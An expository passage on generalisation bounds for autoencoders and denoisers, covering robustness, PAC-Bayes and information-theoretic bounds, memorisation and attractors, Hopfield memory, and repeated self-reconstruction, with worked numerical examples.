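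Suppose that data in 30 dimensions lie along a curve that passes through 100 cells of side 0.1. With a million samples, the new term is 0.22, compared with about 10¹² for the old one, and the whole bound is 0.42 if L = 1. With 10,000 samples, however, the new term is 3.5, which makes the bound vacuous. For the unit square with all 100 cells occupied, the same number of samples gives a new term of 0.86, compared with 0.12 for the old one. Noise can also undo the improvement by scattering the inputs across more cells. If every training input is in its own cell, T equals N and the bound is vacuous for any number of samples.

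A network can generalise well even when its bound is empty. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model can generalise well even if the algorithm that produced it is not robust. For example, if we change the toy projection to return (a + 1, 0) when a lies in a strip one millionth wide, the map jumps and so has no Lipschitz constant, but its average error on the clean segment is only 0.0000005. Xu and Mannor also define a weaker kind of robustness, and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for the gap to vanish as the sample grows.

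### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting cells. They apply to a model with a random component, such as random weights, and compare two probability distributions over that component. One is a prior, chosen without the training data. The other is a posterior, which may depend on them. For errors between 0 and 1, a standard version states that, with probability at least 1 − α,

average error ≤ average training error + λ/(8N) + (KL + ln(1/α))/λ

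The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and λ is a positive number chosen in advance. If KL = 100, N = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the best λ gives a gap of at most 0.07. The dimension of the data does not appear in the bound, although a large network may need a large KL to fit its training data.

*On PAC-Bayesian reconstruction guarantees for VAEs* (Chérief-Abdellatif, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses PAC-Bayesian theory to bound a variational autoencoder's reconstruction error on unseen data, treating the network's weights as random. *Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory* (Mbacke, Clerc and Germain, 2023) instead uses the randomness that the network already has. The prior in the bound is the network's prior over codes, and the posterior is the distribution of codes that the encoder computes for each input.

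Let Δ be the largest L2 distance between two possible inputs, L_D the decoder's Lipschitz constant, and L_E that of the encoder's combined output, the mean and the standard deviation. Write KLᵢ for the divergence between the code distribution of training input xᵢ and the prior. With probability at least 1 − α, the average reconstruction error is at most the average training error plus

(1/λ)(Σᵢ KLᵢ + ln(1/α)) + L_E·L_D·Δ + λΔ²/(8N)

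The term L_E·L_D·Δ does not shrink as N grows. It appears because a new input has its own distribution of codes, which the proof must relate to the distributions for the training inputs. The other terms do not vanish either unless the codes carry almost no information. If the average divergence is KL, the terms with KLᵢ and Δ² add up to at least Δ√(KL/2) for every choice of λ and N.

Mbacke and colleagues computed the bound for two artificial datasets in the plane, with both Lipschitz constants set to 2. For two clusters of points, the lowest bound was 13.5, and the measured error of that network was 0.27. The data had a diameter of about 2.7, so a network that always returned the same data point would have had an error of at most 2.7. For points around a circle, the lowest bound was 19.7 and the measured error was 0.75.

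Smaller Lipschitz constants would help, but only up to a point. The term L_E·L_D·Δ is smaller than Δ only if L_E·L_D is below 1. In that case, reconstruction from the mean code brings every pair of inputs closer together, so the autoencoder can't reconstruct both of two distant inputs accurately.

The bound also holds only for a decoder fixed in advance, so one has to compute it on data not used in training. With such data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound that holds for any network and any dimension. If errors lie between 0 and 1, the average error on new data from the same distribution exceeds the average on 10,000 held-out inputs by at most 0.012, with 95 per cent confidence. The theoretical bounds are therefore much worse than an ordinary test set for estimating this error. Their main use is to show which properties of a network can keep the gap small.

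A newer bound looks much tighter. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders*, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2025) study recommender systems that represent each user as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every item the user has chosen. A single matrix W turns this list into predictions. They trained W on 70 per cent of the users in each of three datasets, hid about half of the other users' choices, and measured how well W predicted the hidden ones. Across seven models per dataset, the bound was 2.01 to 2.09 times the true error. Models with lower bounds also generally ranked the hidden items better.

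The factor of about 2 comes from how Guo and colleagues calculate the bound. To make the calculation feasible, they drop a term that would have let the bound tighten with more data. The remaining bound includes a quantity at least as large as the true error averaged over the prior. They centre the prior very narrowly on the trained model, so the bound is roughly the measured error plus the true error. The calculation also requires knowing how often each pair of items occurs together in the whole population, and anyone who knows this can calculate the true error exactly without a bound. In their experiments, they used the full dataset as the population.

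### Bounds that depend on the code

Other recent results relate the generalisation gap to the amount of information in the code. Futami and Fujisawa (2025), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs*, study autoencoders whose encoder selects a vector from a learned list, the codebook. Their bound on the gap depends on the encoder and codebook but not on the decoder, even when all three are trained together.

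In the setting Futami and Fujisawa analyse, a codebook of 128 vectors gives the decoder only 128 possible inputs, so it has at most 128 different outputs, however many weights it contains. In an experiment on handwritten digits with a codebook of that size, each extra block added about 74,000 parameters to the decoder but barely affected the gap between training and test error. Futami and Fujisawa stress that the decoder still matters, since one that is too simple has a high error on both training and test data. Their first bound on the gap may not approach zero as the training data grow, so they derive another that does.

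Papers also define the generalisation gap differently. *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models* (Chen, Zhu and Shkurti, 2025) derives a bound that covers both the encoder and the decoder, whereas Mbacke and colleagues hold the decoder fixed. But its gap is the difference between the training reconstruction error and a "generation error", the average distance between a randomly generated output and an unrelated real input.

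Even a perfect model can have a large gap by this definition. Suppose a network copies every point of the toy clean segment exactly and also generates points uniformly along it. Its reconstruction error is zero, but its gap is 2/3, because two independent points on the segment are 2/3 apart on average. A bound on the gap is therefore not a bound on the error at new inputs.

For denoising autoencoders, more data can remove only part of the error. Yan and colleagues prove a bound in which the term for limited training data shrinks as the sample grows, but the term for noise along the surface remains. The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights that minimise the loss, which is generally impossible to confirm for a large network.

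### Storing the training data

Stability near the training points does not imply generalisation. Suppose that f copies a training point xᵢ exactly and that, for some c below 1,

‖f(x) − xᵢ‖ ≤ c‖x − xᵢ‖ for every x within ε of xᵢ

Then xᵢ is an attractor. Each pass brings the input closer to xᵢ, and after t passes it is within c^t·ε of xᵢ. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained overparameterised autoencoders, which had far more weights than they needed to fit their data, and found that repeatedly feeding the outputs back in as inputs recovered training images in this way.

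Such a network is ε-δ robust at xᵢ with δ = cε, so it passes the contraction test there. But if a new clean signal x lies within ε of xᵢ, the output is at least (1 − c)‖x − xᵢ‖ away from x. The more strongly the network contracts towards its training points, the worse it copies the clean signals between them. The toy memoriser is the extreme case, with c = 0. It has a robustness radius of 0.25 at every training point for δ = 0.1, and its gap of 0.125 is the largest among the four maps.

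However, memorisation does not always produce a large gap. The memoriser's reconstruction error is the distance from the input to the nearest training point. This distance changes by at most ‖x − y‖ between inputs x and y, even where the output jumps. Xu and Mannor's definition concerns only the error, so a memoriser that stores 10,000 points from the unit square satisfies it with a variation of 0.10 per cell. Its gap is then at most 0.22 with 95 per cent confidence, a tighter bound than the 0.32 for a map with L = 1.

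With enough data, storing examples is a reasonable way to copy new ones. If the memoriser stores N evenly spaced points on the clean segment, its average error there is 1/(2(N − 1)), which is 0.125 for 5 points and 0.001 for 501. This becomes impractical in high dimensions, because covering a ten-dimensional cube with the spacing of the five toy points takes 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, points.

Denoisers show a similar shift from memorising to generalising as the data grow. Suppose that denoising training uses N clean signals and unlimited fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The map that minimises the training loss is the posterior mean for a distribution made up of only those N signals:

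f(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖₂²/(2σ²))

and weights that add up to 1. If the training signals are far apart compared with σ, the nearest one usually receives almost all the weight and the map behaves like the memoriser. If they are close together, the sum approximates the posterior mean for the full distribution.

In the toy problem with σ = 0.1, the best denoiser for the whole segment leaves the input (0.15, 0) almost unchanged. The best denoiser for the five training points maps it to (0.003, 0), almost exactly the training point (0, 0). With 11 evenly spaced training points, the output is (0.155, 0). Reducing the spacing from 0.5 to 0.2 changes the denoiser from one that memorises the training points to a good approximation of the best denoiser for the segment.

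The same spacing in ten dimensions takes 11¹⁰ points, or about 26 billion. If an image denoiser generalises from far fewer examples, its architecture or training must have kept it from reaching the minimiser of its training loss. Generalisation is not guaranteed, however. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that variational autoencoders and diffusion models have memorised training data, which raises privacy and copyright concerns.

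The formula above also describes a kind of memory. *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2026) reviews modern Hopfield networks, which retrieve a stored pattern by averaging all stored patterns with weights proportional to exp(β·y·xᵢ), where y·xᵢ is the inner product. If all the patterns have the same length, this average is exactly the best denoiser for them, with β = 1/σ², so the best denoiser for a small training set is also a memory of that set.

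Lin and colleagues want their own network to memorise. An encoder reduces an image to a list of signs, a recurrent network adjusts the resulting state, and a decoder that reuses the encoder's weights turns that state back into an image. The process repeats until the image stops changing. On images from the STL dataset under attacks and severe damage, they report lower errors than for modern Hopfield networks and another memory model, in many cases by a factor of about ten.

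They also argue that an energy function never increases as the recurrent network runs, so the network settles into an equilibrium. This would not guarantee that it settles on the correct image, since the equilibrium may not match any stored pattern, a known problem in classical Hopfield networks. Recovering a damaged copy of a stored image tests memory, and a network could pass that test without being able to reproduce any new image.

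### Applying an autoencoder to its own output

Autoencoders trained on large datasets can behave differently when fed their own outputs. In *Self-Reconstruction Dynamics for Autoencoder Reconstruction Refinement*, Iyatomi (2026) trained autoencoders on six image datasets with about 45,000 to 146,000 training images each, froze the weights and applied each autoencoder repeatedly, starting from test images. For comparison, Iyatomi searched for the code from which the decoder best reproduced each image. The recoverable error is the difference in squared error between the ordinary reconstruction and the reconstruction from this code.

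Every further pass made the images worse. The squared error had increased by 1.4 to 2.0 times the recoverable error after the second pass, depending on the dataset, and by 8.5 to 13.2 times after the fifth. So neither the test images nor the networks' reconstructions of them were fixed points of the networks. More passes could lead to a stored training image or to a blurred image that resembles many others, but five are not enough to tell which.

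The drift can help correct the first reconstruction. Let y₁ be the output of the first pass and y₂ that of the second. If each pass added the same error, 2y₁ − y₂ would equal the original image. In the experiments, this correction removed 53 to 68 per cent of the recoverable error without further training. But the decoder may not be able to produce the corrected image, and passing that image through the autoencoder again gave a result worse than y₁.

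Iyatomi also trained a separate network to correct the code itself. It removed an average of 38.6 per cent of the recoverable error when given one step of the drift and 45.3 per cent when given two. Giving it another image's drift made the results much worse, so the drift contains information about the individual image. Since the decoder stayed fixed, the improvement shows that part of the error on new images comes from the code the encoder produces.

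### A small gap without noise removal

The identity map has no reconstruction error on any distribution, so its generalisation gap is zero even if the distribution of clean signals changes. It has no gap in denoising either, because its recovery error is the size of the noise, which is the same on average for training signals and new ones. In the earlier toy example with Gaussian noise, its average squared recovery error is twice that of the projection, but measuring the gap would not distinguish the two maps.

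A constant map can also have almost no generalisation gap. If a network always returns the mean of its N training signals, and the data have variance v, its expected squared error is (1 − 1/N)v on the training signals and (1 + 1/N)v on new ones, so the gap is 2v/N. For 10,000 signals from the clean segment, v is 1/3 and the gap is below 0.0001, but both errors are about 0.33. An autoencoder with a single codebook vector, an extreme case that Futami and Fujisawa discuss, behaves this way.

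Some designers rule out the identity by constraining W. The recommender models that Guo and colleagues study usually have zeros on the diagonal of W, so the prediction for each item depends only on the user's other choices. This constraint suits predicting hidden choices, but it can harm ordinary denoising, because a noisy reading carries information about its own clean value. In the earlier Gaussian example with independent coordinates, the best denoiser halves each reading. With zeros on the diagonal, the best linear map returns zero for every input, and the average squared error per coordinate rises from 0.5 to 1.
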